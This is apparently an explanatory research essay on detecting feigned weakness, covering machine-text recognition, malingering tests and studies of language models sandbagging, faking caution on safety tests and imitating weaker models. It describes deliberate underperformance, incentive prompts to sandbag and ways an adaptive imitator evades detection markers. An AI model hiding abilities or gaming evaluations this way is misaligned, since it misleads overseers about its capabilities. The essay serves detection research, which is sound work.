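People who often use language models for writing can be much better at recognising machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave five such readers 300 articles, half of them by models. The majority vote was wrong about only one. In the hardest test, the model o1-Pro wrote 30 articles with instructions to avoid the clues these readers said they looked for. The majority still judged all 30 correctly, as well as all 30 human articles. With only 30 machine articles, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The models date from 2024, so current ones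 may be harder to recognise.

Forced informality didn't expose these articles as machine-written, and it helped to mislead one reader, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and caught none of the humanized articles. This reader had already missed most of o1-Pro's ordinary articles, which were also fairly informal. Another reader wrongly flagged 7 of the 30 human articles in the humanized test, compared with at most 2 in each earlier test, so suspicion of disguised text can lead readers to mistake human writing for machine text.

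The humanized articles did have other excesses. They often quoted real people, and used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." for them much more than human journalists do. The titles could be an overshoot, if the model added them to make its sources sound real, or they could just be one of its habits. Readers also noticed odd word choices, such as describing genes as "honed".

Many readers describe machine writing as having too much of something. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, studied 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors flagged text as machine-written, along with surveys of 74 students. Both groups often used words such as "too" and "overly", but editors complained of text that was "too enthusiastic" and students of text that was "super neutral". Each group was noticing what seemed out of place, since people expect neutrality from an encyclopedia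 but not from a conversation. The researchers didn't check whether these suspicions were correct.

The students also disagreed about whether machine text tends to have errors or lack them. *DAMAGE* (2025), an audit of humanizers, found that bad ones produce invented citations, meaningless phrases and stray comments such as "(??????)". In the sample that Wang and colleagues examined, 11 commercial tools each changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in 35 to 65% of the texts that had any. A reader would usually need the original text to notice these changes. None of these errors look like exaggerations of the mistakes people make.

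There is little evidence on whether readers recognise mistakes that a model makes on purpose to seem human. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), people found sentences less natural as the rate of artificial typos rose from 10% to 70%, but even 10% is far more than most people produce.

The closest test, *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), had models write programs containing the kinds of bugs that students make. About 68% of the fakes had one of two textbook mistakes, while the real bugs were messier and more varied. Yet judges took 84% of the fakes for students' work and rated their mistakes as more plausible than the real ones, on average (4.27 versus 3.78). Being too typical seems to have made the fakes more convincing.

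## Does a model that pretends to be weak fail in ways a weak model would not?

Language models that pretend to be weak can fail in ways that reveal the pretense, for example by answering E to half the questions on a test. But the clearest signs come from small models that researchers openly told to do badly. A strong model that failed only the hardest questions could look just like a weak one.

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, so a model that hid an ability would seem safer than it is. The target of the imitation is a weaker model, and the baseline is the strong model's performance at full ability. Psychologists have worked for decades on a similar problem with people who fake memory loss.

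### Scoring worse than a guesser

Suppose a man claims to have forgotten everything about his old job. He takes a test on it with 100 questions, each with four options. If he really remembers nothing, he can only guess, and he should get about 25 right. He gets 12. The probability that a guesser would do this badly is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.25^{k}\, 0.75^{100-k} \approx 0.001$$

The most likely explanation is that he recognised many of the right answers and avoided them, since someone who knows nothing can't reliably do worse than chance.

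His score is an overshoot. If he could have answered all 100 questions correctly, his shift score is (12 − 100) / (25 − 100) = 1.17. Examiners usually have to study the target to find its typical value, but here they can calculate it from the number of options per question.

*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes the real case of a Dutch suspect, called Randy, who said he couldn't remember stabbing his girlfriend. Forensic scientists reconstructed the crime, and the police kept the details from him and his lawyer. A psychologist asked him 20 questions that only someone who remembered the stabbing could answer, such as where the wounds were. Each question had two options, and Randy chose the wrong one 14 times. Someone guessing would get at least 14 wrong about 6% of the time.

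If Randy was guessing, he had a less than 6% chance of scoring so badly. Jelicic wrongly concludes from this that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. A faker who got each question wrong 70% of the time would have a 19% chance of exactly 14 wrong answers, compared with 3.7% for a guesser, so that score is about five times as likely from the faker. If faking and guessing were equally likely to begin with, that leaves a 16% chance that Randy was guessing. The case against him also rested on other evidence, including a high score on a questionnaire about implausible symptoms.

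### Why many human fakers escape

Many people who fake ignorance don't score far enough below chance to prove they are faking. In the laboratory studies that Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) review in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, testing for below-chance scores caught 40 to 60% of fakers. About 40% of participants said they had deliberately chosen wrong answers. Another 45 to 50% had figured out how the test worked and mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were guessing.

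Mixing right and wrong answers convincingly is hard, though. When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch between them about 60% of the time instead of 50%. A faker who switched between right and wrong answers that often would have a shift score of 60/50 = 1.2, which is an overshoot even though the total score may be ordinary.

Orthey and colleagues tested this idea on 73 students who pretended to be red-green colour-blind and said they had mixed right and wrong answers. In each of 100 trials, the students saw a red square and a green square and had to pick the green one. For comparison, the researchers simulated thousands of people who guessed every time. In the basic version, the number of right answers couldn't distinguish fakers from guessers (AUROC 0.53), but the number of switches did somewhat better (0.69).

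In another version, some squares were vivid and others faint. Vividness shouldn't matter to someone who can't tell the colours apart, but 28% of the fakers gave answers that depended significantly on it, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. But the fakers disagreed about what a colour-blind person would do. Of those whose answers depended on vividness, 60% got more right when the colours were vivid, and 40% got fewer right.

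People also fake too much weakness when a test looks harder than it is. The Test of Memory Malingering shows people 50 drawings and then asks them to pick each one out of a pair. Jelicic explains that patients with real memory disorders do well on it, so a score below 45 suggests faking, even if it is above the 25 expected from guessing. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* classes this as a "floor-effect" strategy, which uses tasks that fakers wrongly think impaired people can't do. In a small experiment from *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, the test caught 80% of people who were told to fake and wrongly flagged none of the honest participants.

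How hard a task seems also affects how much people exaggerate. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) examined results from 1,032 people with claims such as brain injury or chronic pain. On two of the three tests, the sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores. Orthey and colleagues also describe a 1991 experiment in which fakers did worse than chance on easy questions and moved towards chance as the questions got harder. People who answer honestly instead score high on easy questions and fall towards chance on harder ones.

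Examiners can catch fakers who score above chance, but only if they know how people with a real impairment perform. Similarly, catching a model that pretends to be weak but scores above chance requires knowing how a weak model performs.

### Small models told to do badly

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tried below-chance testing on three small language models after publicly registering the hypotheses and analysis. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right. Cacioli instructed the models to "deliberately underperform" and to answer as a much weaker model would.

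None of the 12 combinations of model and subject produced a score significantly below chance. The lowest was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B on law. The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly did not follow the instruction and gave the same answer as before to 61–89% of the questions, depending on the subject.

But Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored 2.4% on economics and Phi 3.0%. They evidently didn't treat "underperform" as an instruction to find the right answer and choose another. There are also other easy ways to produce worse answers, such as adding random errors, and these push a score towards chance but not below it.

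Another instruction was to answer as a struggling undergraduate. Averaged over the four subjects, Qwen scored 44% (45% when answering normally), Llama 39% (40%) and Phi 44% (42%). If such a student should score noticeably lower than the model, Qwen and Llama barely moved towards that target, and Phi moved slightly away from it. This fits a finding in *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) that models with weaker maths skills usually simulate maths students better than stronger models do.

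### Answering E

Llama followed the instruction to underperform, but mostly by favouring certain letters. Always answering E would get about a tenth of ten-option questions right, the same as guessing. The overall score would therefore look like ignorance, even though giving the same letter every time would be very strange.

Cacioli measured this with entropy, which is high when the answers are spread evenly over the letters and low when they crowd onto a few. If a model chooses the ten letters with frequencies $p_1$ to $p_{10}$, then

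$$\text{normalised entropy} = -\frac{p_1 \log p_1 + p_2 \log p_2 + \dots + p_{10} \log p_{10}}{\log 10}$$

Entropy is 1 when a model uses all ten letters equally, about 0.30 when it uses two letters equally, and 0 when it always uses the same letter. In the first experiment, Llama's entropy fell from 0.977 to 0.793 when it had to underperform, and E and F together made up 58% of its answers.

To check whether E and F just happened to hold the most tempting wrong answers, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave the same models the same 2,000 questions and also rotated the options, so that each answer moved to a different letter. With the original order, Llama's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7% under the instruction, and its entropy from 0.972 to 0.681. It answered E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and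 49.9% after, so it preferred the letter or its position, not what the option said.

Llama's accuracy therefore depended heavily on the position of the right answer. After the rotation, it got 72.1% of questions right when the answer was E but only 4.3% when it was A. When told to do badly, it scored much higher on the E questions than its average of 38.0% when answering honestly.

Some of Llama's knowledge still affected its answers, though, which is a form of leakage. When E was correct, Llama chose it 72.1% of the time. If it had chosen E half the time regardless of what the options said, it would have been right on only about half of those questions.

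Cacioli's main preregistered test was whether at least half of the answers would keep the same letter after the rotation. Only 37.3% did, while 19.7% followed the text of the option to its new letter, so the result was officially ambiguous. But the 50% threshold was probably too strict. If Llama had drawn its answers at random from the same lopsided mix of letters both times, about 31% would have matched by chance. The result suggests that Llama leaned towards certain letters without tying each question to a fixed one.

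Cacioli tried more detailed instructions in a third experiment, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), with Llama-3-8B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows some of the results, with the share of answers that went to each model's favourite letter:

| Instruction | Llama-3-8B: entropy | Favourite letter | Llama-3.1-8B: entropy | Favourite letter |
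|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.971 | 14% | 0.983 | 15% |
| Underperform | 0.696 | 50% | 0.597 | 64% |
| Imitate a lower level of ability | 0.530 | 53% | 0.502 | 72% |
| Choose the least likely option | 0.803 | 36% | 0.621 | 57% |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 0.006 | 99.9% | 0.202 | 87% |

The last instruction describes what a human faker does to score below chance. It seems to have been too complicated for these models, which disregarded the content of the questions and chose option I almost every time. As a result, Llama-3-8B got 9.9% right, almost exactly what a guesser would get.

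Under every other instruction, both models did better on the questions they found easier when answering honestly. Real weakness produces the same pattern, whereas the human fakers in the 1991 experiment did worst on easy questions. So these models' pretense was visible in which letters they chose, rather than in failures on questions that were too easy to get wrong.

### Would a weak model also favour one letter?

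Favouring one letter is a useful sign that a model is pretending to be weak only if honest weak models don't do the same. As a rough check, Cacioli gave the two Llama models nonsense questions with real options, so that there was nothing to know, and real questions with the instruction to pick any option. In both cases the models used the letters fairly evenly, with entropies between 0.907 and 0.960.

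Those figures come from the same models when they were shown no question, not from weaker models, which might have stronger habits. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites earlier work in which reordering the options substantially changed honest models' scores. When Cacioli asked for a letter without showing any question, both Llama models gave the same letter every time. The false-alarm rate for ordinary weak models is therefore unknown.

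The models Cacioli tested have between 4 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than today's leading models. A more capable model could choose plausible wrong answers and spread them evenly over the letters, and entropy wouldn't reveal it. Cacioli describes a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which the most advanced models then available could already sandbag undetected 16 to 36% of the time, even when programs monitored their written reasoning.

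### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

Which questions a model gets wrong matters as well as how many. A student who gets long division right but simple addition wrong has probably copied someone's work or failed the addition on purpose. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that testing organisations use to design exams, makes this idea precise.

The theory gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. It also gives each question a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In the usual version,

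$$\text{probability of passing} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{discrimination} \times (\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

or $P = 1/(1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)})$, where *a* is discrimination, *b* is difficulty and θ is ability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. With a discrimination of 1.5, someone whose ability is 2 points above a question's difficulty passes it 95% of the time, and someone 2 points below passes it 5% of the time. Researchers estimate all these numbers from the answers of many test-takers.

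Person-fit statistics measure how surprising someone's answers are, given that person's estimated ability. A common one is

$$l_z = \frac{\text{log-probability of the answers} - \text{its expected value}}{\text{its standard deviation}}$$

and a very negative value means that the pattern is unusual. For example, take a test with five easy questions, which a given student should pass 90% of the time, and five hard ones, which the student should pass 10% of the time. All three students below score 5 out of 10:

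| Easy questions passed | Hard questions passed | Person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 2 | −3.16 |

Suppose a strong model could pass all ten questions but failed five at random to seem average. It would usually pass two or three of the hard ones, so its person-fit would be −3.16 or lower. If it failed the five hard ones instead, its person-fit would be 1.05, which would look normal. Person-fit can therefore detect careless sandbagging, but it can't distinguish a consistent imitation of weakness from real weakness.

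Llama's preference for E should also produce a poor fit, because the model would get hard questions right when the answer is E and easy ones wrong when the answer is A. Cacioli didn't calculate person-fit, so this is a prediction.

### Models that pretended to be cautious

Person-fit worked well in an experiment in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), but the models were acting more cautious than usual on a safety test rather than hiding a skill. The test had 196 harmful requests, and a model passed each one by refusing it. The "ability" in the formula was therefore a tendency to refuse, and a difficult question was a request that most models complied with.

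The researchers told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. Some models had to do this throughout, others only for the type of harm they were worst at refusing, and others only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers used three versions of the wording, one of which gave the model an incentive.

The researchers flagged a run if its person-fit was −0.87 or lower, a level that 10% of 171 ordinary models reached:

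| When the model acted cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only on its weakest type of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only when a certain phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Throughout the test | 11 of 31 (35%) |

For each version of the wording, the test flagged 80 to 100% of the selectively cautious runs. These models refused requests that few models refuse and complied with others that most refuse. Models that were cautious throughout mostly resembled naturally more cautious models, so their answers fit the theory. The exception was the version with an incentive, where the test flagged 7 of 10 such runs. With only 10 or 11 runs for each combination, the individual percentages are imprecise.

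To catch models that were cautious throughout, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's tendency to refuse with its past record. The median increase for these models was 1.69 points, which would raise the chance of refusal from its usual 50% to 84% on a request with a discrimination of 1. Adding this check brought detection to 94–97% for all three kinds of caution.

The combined method has two drawbacks. It flags a model that fails either test, so its false-alarm rate can't be lower than that of person-fit alone, which was 10%. It also requires a record of how the model performed when it wasn't pretending. If the model had pretended to be weak in the same way in every previous test, the comparison would show no change.

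As with detectors of machine-written essays, many of the flags would be false positives if selectively cautious models were rare. If only 5 of 100 models were selectively cautious, about two thirds of the models that person-fit flagged would not be.

How well these results apply to hidden skills is uncertain. The mathematics is the same, but a model can act cautious by refusing almost anything, without knowing much about it, while pretending to be bad at chemistry requires judging which questions a poor chemist would fail. A clumsy attempt might stand out more than fake caution does, but a model that failed only the hardest questions would still have a good fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also relied on instructions and didn't test models trained to avoid detection.

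### Honest models fail strangely too

A sandbagging model has to resemble weak models, whose patterns of right and wrong answers are often unusual. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 1,100 medical exam questions to 71 models without asking any of them to pretend to be weak. They fitted item response theory separately to each of 11 topics and calculated person-fit for every model on every topic. Unusual patterns occurred at all levels of ability but were most common among weak models.

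Some models did better on harder questions. CodeLlama, the weakest of the 71, passed 9.6% of the easy questions and 13.7% of the medium ones. Four of the 15 weakest models showed this kind of reversal, but so did some of the best. Codex-mini, which ranked third, passed 88.5% of the easiest questions and 98.1% of the next-easiest group.

These reversals could easily look like sandbagging. A person who did worse on the easiest test questions than on slightly harder ones would seem suspicious, because most people learn the easy material first. Models don't learn in that order. A rare fact may appear often in a model's training text, and a simple question may be confusingly worded. Luo and colleagues suggest that some models respond more to a question's format than to its difficulty.

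CodeLlama scored 9.6% on four-option questions, where random guessing would average 25%. The model may have known the answers and avoided them, but it may simply have often failed to follow the instruction to reply with a single letter. Before treating a below-chance score as evidence of hidden knowledge, an examiner should check that the model chose wrong options.

A false-alarm rate based on models of all abilities can therefore be too low for the case that matters most. Suppose an ordinary model has a 10% chance of a suspicious person-fit but an ordinary *weak* model has a 30% chance, and the test flags 90% of sandbagging models. The likelihood ratio is 9 when the comparison is with models in general, but only 3 when it is with weak ones. An examiner who wants to know whether a low-scoring model is really weak should use the second figure. (These rates are invented, because Luo and colleagues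 don't give one for each level of ability.)

### Failures that depend on the stakes

Another way to find sandbagging is to look at when a model fails. A truly weak model should do equally badly no matter what a good score would lead to.

*Propensities Please* (2026) includes an experiment that gives a model a reason to sandbag, or covertly underperform. The instructions say that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would lead to changes that stop the model from helping users. They also say that it has already answered 10 questions correctly and that any model with more than 10 correct answers will lose some of its abilities. If a model could normally answer the next question but fails it after reading this, the threat is the likely reason. According to the paper, sandbagging is hard to detect because an examiner may not know what the model can really do.

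Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the hidden ability themselves. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, so an examiner without the password sees only the low score. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task.

Even without a password, a series of scores may help distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test for this, although Cacioli notes that it has not been tested on real models.

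A simplified example shows why the order of the failures matters. Suppose a model answers 24 questions in random order and gets 11 right. That could easily be an honest score. But if 10 or more of the 11 are among the first 12 questions, the results look very different. If the model's ability stayed the same throughout, the probability of this happening by chance would be

$$\frac{\binom{12}{10}\binom{12}{1} + \binom{12}{11}\binom{12}{0}}{\binom{24}{11}} \approx 0.0003$$

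or about 1 in 3,100. A technical fault could also cause a sudden drop, so the examiner would still have to rule that out. And the method works only if the model shows what it can do before it starts to hide it. A model that underperformed from the first question would leave no drop to find.

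## Can a strong model reproduce a weaker one's mistakes?

Strong models can sometimes match a weaker model's score, but they rarely reproduce its individual mistakes. A strong model only has to fail a believable set of questions to seem weak, but to pass for a particular weaker model, it would have to give the same wrong answers.

### Three ways to copy a quiz result

Suppose Tom gets three of six questions right in a quiz on capital cities. Mira knows all the answers and tries to fill in the quiz as he would. The last three columns show attempts that copy him more and more closely.

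| Country | Correct answer | Tom | Same score | Same questions missed | Same wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris | Lyon | Paris | Paris |
| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | Osaka | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| Egypt | Cairo | Cairo | Alexandria | Cairo | Cairo |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Perth | Sydney |
| Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul | Ankara | Izmir | Istanbul |
| Canada | Ottawa | Calgary | Ottawa | Toronto | Calgary |

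If Mira matches only Tom's score, her answers look odd, because hardly anyone knows Ankara but not Paris, and a person-fit statistic would probably flag them. Her mistakes look like real ignorance if she misses the same questions as Tom, but someone with his answer sheet could still spot the fake unless she also gave his wrong answers.

Some wrong answers are easier to predict than others. Many people think Sydney and Istanbul are capitals, so Mira could guess those mistakes without knowing Tom. He said Calgary because his cousin lives there, and only someone who knows him well would expect that.

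When researchers simulate a whole class, they usually correlate the simulated pass rates with the real ones to check whether the same questions are hard for both groups. This correlation doesn't measure whether the overall score is right. If every simulated pass rate were 20 points too high, the correlation would still be 1.

### Pretending to be GPT-4o

In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues found that models could aim for a particular test score but had limited success copying a weaker model's answers. In 2026, an independent researcher studied the same problem in a one-day project by asking newer models to imitate older ones.

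The clearest result came from four-option multiple-choice maths questions, 105 of which GPT-4o had answered wrongly. Answering normally, GPT 5.4 gave the same wrong answer to 24 of these. When prompted to consider what errors GPT-4o was likely to make, it matched 52. GPT 5.4 had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

This is better than choosing wrong answers at random. With three wrong options per question, a model that picked a wrong answer at random for all 105 questions would match GPT-4o on about 35. But many of the matches could be mistakes that lots of weak models would make, like Sydney and Istanbul.

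To check this, the researcher changed only the name of the model to be imitated. On questions where the two named models had given different answers, GPT 5.4 gave the same answer under both names 93.4% of the time (197 of 211), and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 96.6% of the time (202 of 209). Both seem to have copied a general level of ability, since copying the individual models should have changed their answers far more often.

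On the maths questions, asking Opus to predict the older model's mistakes made its imitation worse, because it usually predicted that the older model would get the answer right and then gave the right answer itself.

GPT 5.4 shared some of GPT-4o's mistakes even when it wasn't imitating it. Answering normally, it matched about 23% of GPT-4o's wrong answers but only about 9% of those of Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from a different company. An examiner who found a few shared mistakes might therefore be seeing a similarity between models from the same company rather than imitation.

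A reader pointed out a more serious gap, which is that the experiment counted matches only on questions GPT-4o got wrong. If the prompt simply made GPT 5.4 choose the most tempting wrong answer every time, GPT 5.4 would match many of GPT-4o's mistakes, but it would also fail every question GPT-4o got right. The main result wouldn't show those failures. A full comparison would also include the questions GPT-4o got right.

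A further test on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 27B, supports this concern. The same kind of prompt made the model less confident in its answers but hardly more like the older model. The two models' agreement across all questions rose only from 56.0% to 56.2%.

### How much could an answer sheet prove?

Copying half of a model's mistakes may sound impressive, but it would be a poor disguise. Suppose a company says it is running an old model, and an examiner has 20 questions that the old model is known to have answered wrongly. Say that the real model would repeat each wrong answer with a probability of 90%, while an imitator would match it with a probability of 50%, roughly what GPT 5.4 managed. If the company's model matches 10 of the 20, the likelihood ratio of imitator to real model is

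$$\frac{0.5^{10} \times 0.5^{10}}{0.9^{10} \times 0.1^{10}} \approx 27{,}000$$

The 90% is invented, and the calculation treats the questions as independent. The examiner would need to measure how consistently the old model repeats its own answers under the same settings, because settings can change the score a lot. Claude 3 Haiku got 37.6% of the maths questions right when it had to answer at once and 84.8% when it could reason step by step. With reasoning, the supposedly weaker model did better than GPT 5.4 did without it (74.4%).

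The test also requires an answer sheet from the model being imitated. A new model can hide an ability without claiming to be any existing model, and then the examiner has no such answer sheet and has to know what kinds of mistakes weak test-takers make in general.

### Simulated students make too few mistakes

Much of the evidence comes from education, where researchers want to use simulated students to test exam questions and train teachers. Models told to play a weak student often keep getting the answers right.

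In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four exams to 21 models, with and without an instruction to answer as a weak student. The instruction typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and lowered it in only 47 of the 84 combinations of model and exam. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher as a weak student on all four exams.

The instructions were deliberately vague about what a weak student is like, so more detail might have helped. But the models were also poor at choosing which questions to get wrong. On the US medical licensing exam, over 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions that medical students had found hardest. A model that gets nearly everything right can't use its own errors to predict which questions students will find hard.

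Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models directly with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, who read short texts and answered questions about them. One half of the pupils, which served as the target, got 68.7% of the answers right. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% when told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might not always be correct. Even if it would have scored 100% as itself, its shift score would be only

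$$\frac{97.4 - 100}{68.7 - 100} \approx 0.08$$

The other five models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Nearly every pupil they simulated was close to perfect, so the scores were spread far more narrowly than those of real pupils. Random guessing produced a spread closer to the real one.

Some of this gap has causes other than ability. The children worked for up to 45 minutes, and some may have got tired or bored, which doesn't happen to a model told to be ten years old.

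### The right score from the wrong questions

Balog and Bakken also tried several ways of lowering the model's score. In one, they told the model to get about 65–70% of the answers right. In another, they replaced some of its correct answers with wrong ones at random until the average matched the pupils'.

They also limited the model's memory. The model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and then had to answer from those facts alone. In a variation, it saw the question first but could keep only two facts. The table gives the results for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite.

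| Method | Distance from pupils' average score | Correlation with pupils' pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be a fifth-grader | 28.5 points | 0.29 |
| Told to get 65–70% right | 7.3 points | 0.34 |
| Correct answers replaced at random | 0.1 points | 0.27 |
| Four facts from the text | 3.1 points | 0.30 |
| Two facts chosen for the question | 23.8 points | 0.45 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.41 |
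| The other half of the real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |

Replacing answers at random necessarily gave almost exactly the right score, but it gave the model no information about which questions children find hard. Choosing facts for the question gave the best correlation but left the score far too high. None of the methods came close to the real pupils on both score and correlation.

The test mixed question types, which probably explains the result for random guessing, even though a guesser can't know which questions are hard. Guessing works half the time on true-or-false questions but rarely on questions that require ticking several correct boxes, and the pupils also found the tick-box questions hardest. A correlation of 0.4 on this test can therefore come from the format alone.

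Asking for a particular score doesn't work on every model. Llama-3.3-70B was also told to get 65–70% right but still scored about 28 points above the pupils.

An instruction to act weak asks the model to pretend, whereas the memory limit is closer to a handicap, since the model no longer has the full text when it answers. The choice of facts seems to have mattered little, because keeping four random facts from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four the model picked as most important.

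### When the same questions are hard

Other simulations match real students more closely on which questions are hard. *Take Out Your Calculators* tested this on 631 maths questions from a national US assessment. Models played classes of up to 300 students at four skill levels, and the researchers compared the simulated pass rates with those of real students. The correlation reached 0.82 for 12th-graders when the researchers combined three of Google's Gemma models.

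Gemma's success probably wasn't all imitation. One of the three models could solve only 74% of the questions when answering normally. If students struggle with the same questions, leakage of the model's real weakness will make its simulation more accurate. A stronger model lacks this advantage, which may be why Llama-3.3-70B, which could solve 92%, gave a poorer simulation.

Using a weaker model to predict question difficulty helps only if the model makes mistakes on the questions that real examinees find hard. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points out that a very strong model may make too few errors to distinguish hard questions from easy ones, while a very weak one may make many errors on questions that examinees find easy.

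Even the better simulations mostly failed to predict which mistakes students make. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, the most common wrong answer among simulated students matched the most common one among real students on only about 31–47% of questions, depending on the model. The worst models did about as well as chance, which is 25–33% because each question has three or four wrong options. The paper puts chance at 20–25%, but that figure counts the correct answer as one of the options.

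### Mistakes that don't last

A multiple-choice question allows only a few mistakes, but a student in conversation can go wrong in many more ways, and simulations rarely reproduce the mistake the real student made.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used real online chats between maths tutors and middle-school students. A model was given the conversation so far and had to write the student's next message. When the real student had made an error, models given four kinds of prompt made the same error only 1–3% of the time. One of these prompts contained a personality profile based on the whole conversation, including the part still to come.

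Small models trained on other students' messages reproduced the error 5–8% of the time. More training, meant to make the messages more realistic overall, improved most other measures but lowered the match on errors, from 8.2% to 5.8% for the smallest model.

These low figures have no human benchmark. Nobody measured how often an experienced tutor could predict the student's exact error, or whether the student would make it again the next day. Even a perfect simulation might score far below 100%.

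Simulated students also give up their mistakes too easily, since real misconceptions are often stubborn. According to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models tend to treat any sign of correction as a cue to drop the misconception and solve the problem correctly. A tutor could check whether a student is simulated by giving a vague or misleading hint and seeing whether the student suddenly understands everything.

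A related problem arises when models simulate poor attention rather than a lack of knowledge. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play students with various levels of ADHD symptoms. The models described themselves in much the same way throughout a conversation, but their behaviour showed fewer symptoms as an open conversation went on. Regular questions about specific school situations removed nearly all of this drift. Asking a simulated student about its difficulties can therefore make the simulation seem more stable than it is.

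*StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. But Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that fluent conversation can hide unrealistic mistakes.

### Pretending to be a child

Earlier work gave more reason to think that models can lower their apparent ability. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 short conversations. Each conversation included a classic test of whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken.

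In one version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks children where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because that's where the chocolate is. Most children get it right by about four and a half.

Overall, the simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language as their supposed age rose. But GPT-4 was often right about the chocolate even when playing a one-year-old. One simulated child gave the correct answer in baby talk, "Cup-cup! Choco!"

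In another reply, a model playing a two-year-old correctly answered that Maxi would look in the cupboard, then added a note explaining that a child of that age wouldn't yet understand what Maxi knows. The model was apparently attempting to give the wrong answer but mixed up which one that was.

A more recent experiment covers a wider range of abilities. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, built ten online tasks modelled on a standard intelligence test for children. They told GPT-5.4 to act as a child of a given age, with these results:

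| Age | Share of maximum score | Memory, compared with that age | Visual reasoning, compared with that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 53% | 5.3 SD above | 2.0 SD below |
| 10 | 49% | 5.3 SD above | 2.9 SD below |
| 13 | 46% | 4.7 SD above | 3.2 SD below |
| 16 | 52% | 4.5 SD above | 3.2 SD below |

(SD stands for standard deviations. The comparisons are approximate, because the tasks only resemble those in the original test.)

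GPT-5.4 did about equally well whatever age it was supposed to be. Its memory was perfect every time, while its visual reasoning was poor. These results would be extraordinary in a seven-year-old, but the model wasn't exaggerating childishness. Its strengths and weaknesses were probably its own.

Shen and colleagues then added explicit limits on vocabulary, reasoning and memory, based on recordings and writing by real children. GPT-5.4's total now rose with age, from 41% for the youngest group to 50% for the oldest, but its memory remained almost perfect.

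With Qwen3.6-Plus, the limits went too far. When told only that it was ten, its memory score was 3.9 standard deviations above the norm. With the limits for ages 9 to 11, it was 2.2 below. If the model's score with only an age label is the baseline, the shift score is

$$\frac{-2.2 - 3.9}{0 - 3.9} \approx 1.6$$

This is a clear overshoot, which is rare in this area. But the limits included a device that restricted what the model could remember from one page to the next. The overshoot may have occurred because this device was too strict, rather than because the model overestimates how much ten-year-olds forget.

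## Does the signal survive an imitator who knows about the test?

An imitator who knows which marker an examiner will check can usually make that marker look normal. Hiding every sign of imitation at once is much harder. Differences too small to notice in one text can also become obvious across many texts.

An adaptive imitator knows or guesses the test and adjusts to pass it. Mira did this in her second batch of fakes, when she cut her average to Tom's 3 exclamation marks so that the guests could no longer catch her by looking for too many. The guests could still suspect emails that were too close to the average. But if Mira hears about that rule, she can write five fakes with 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6 exclamation marks, the same numbers as in Tom's real emails. Then no rule based on that count alone can separate the two sets.

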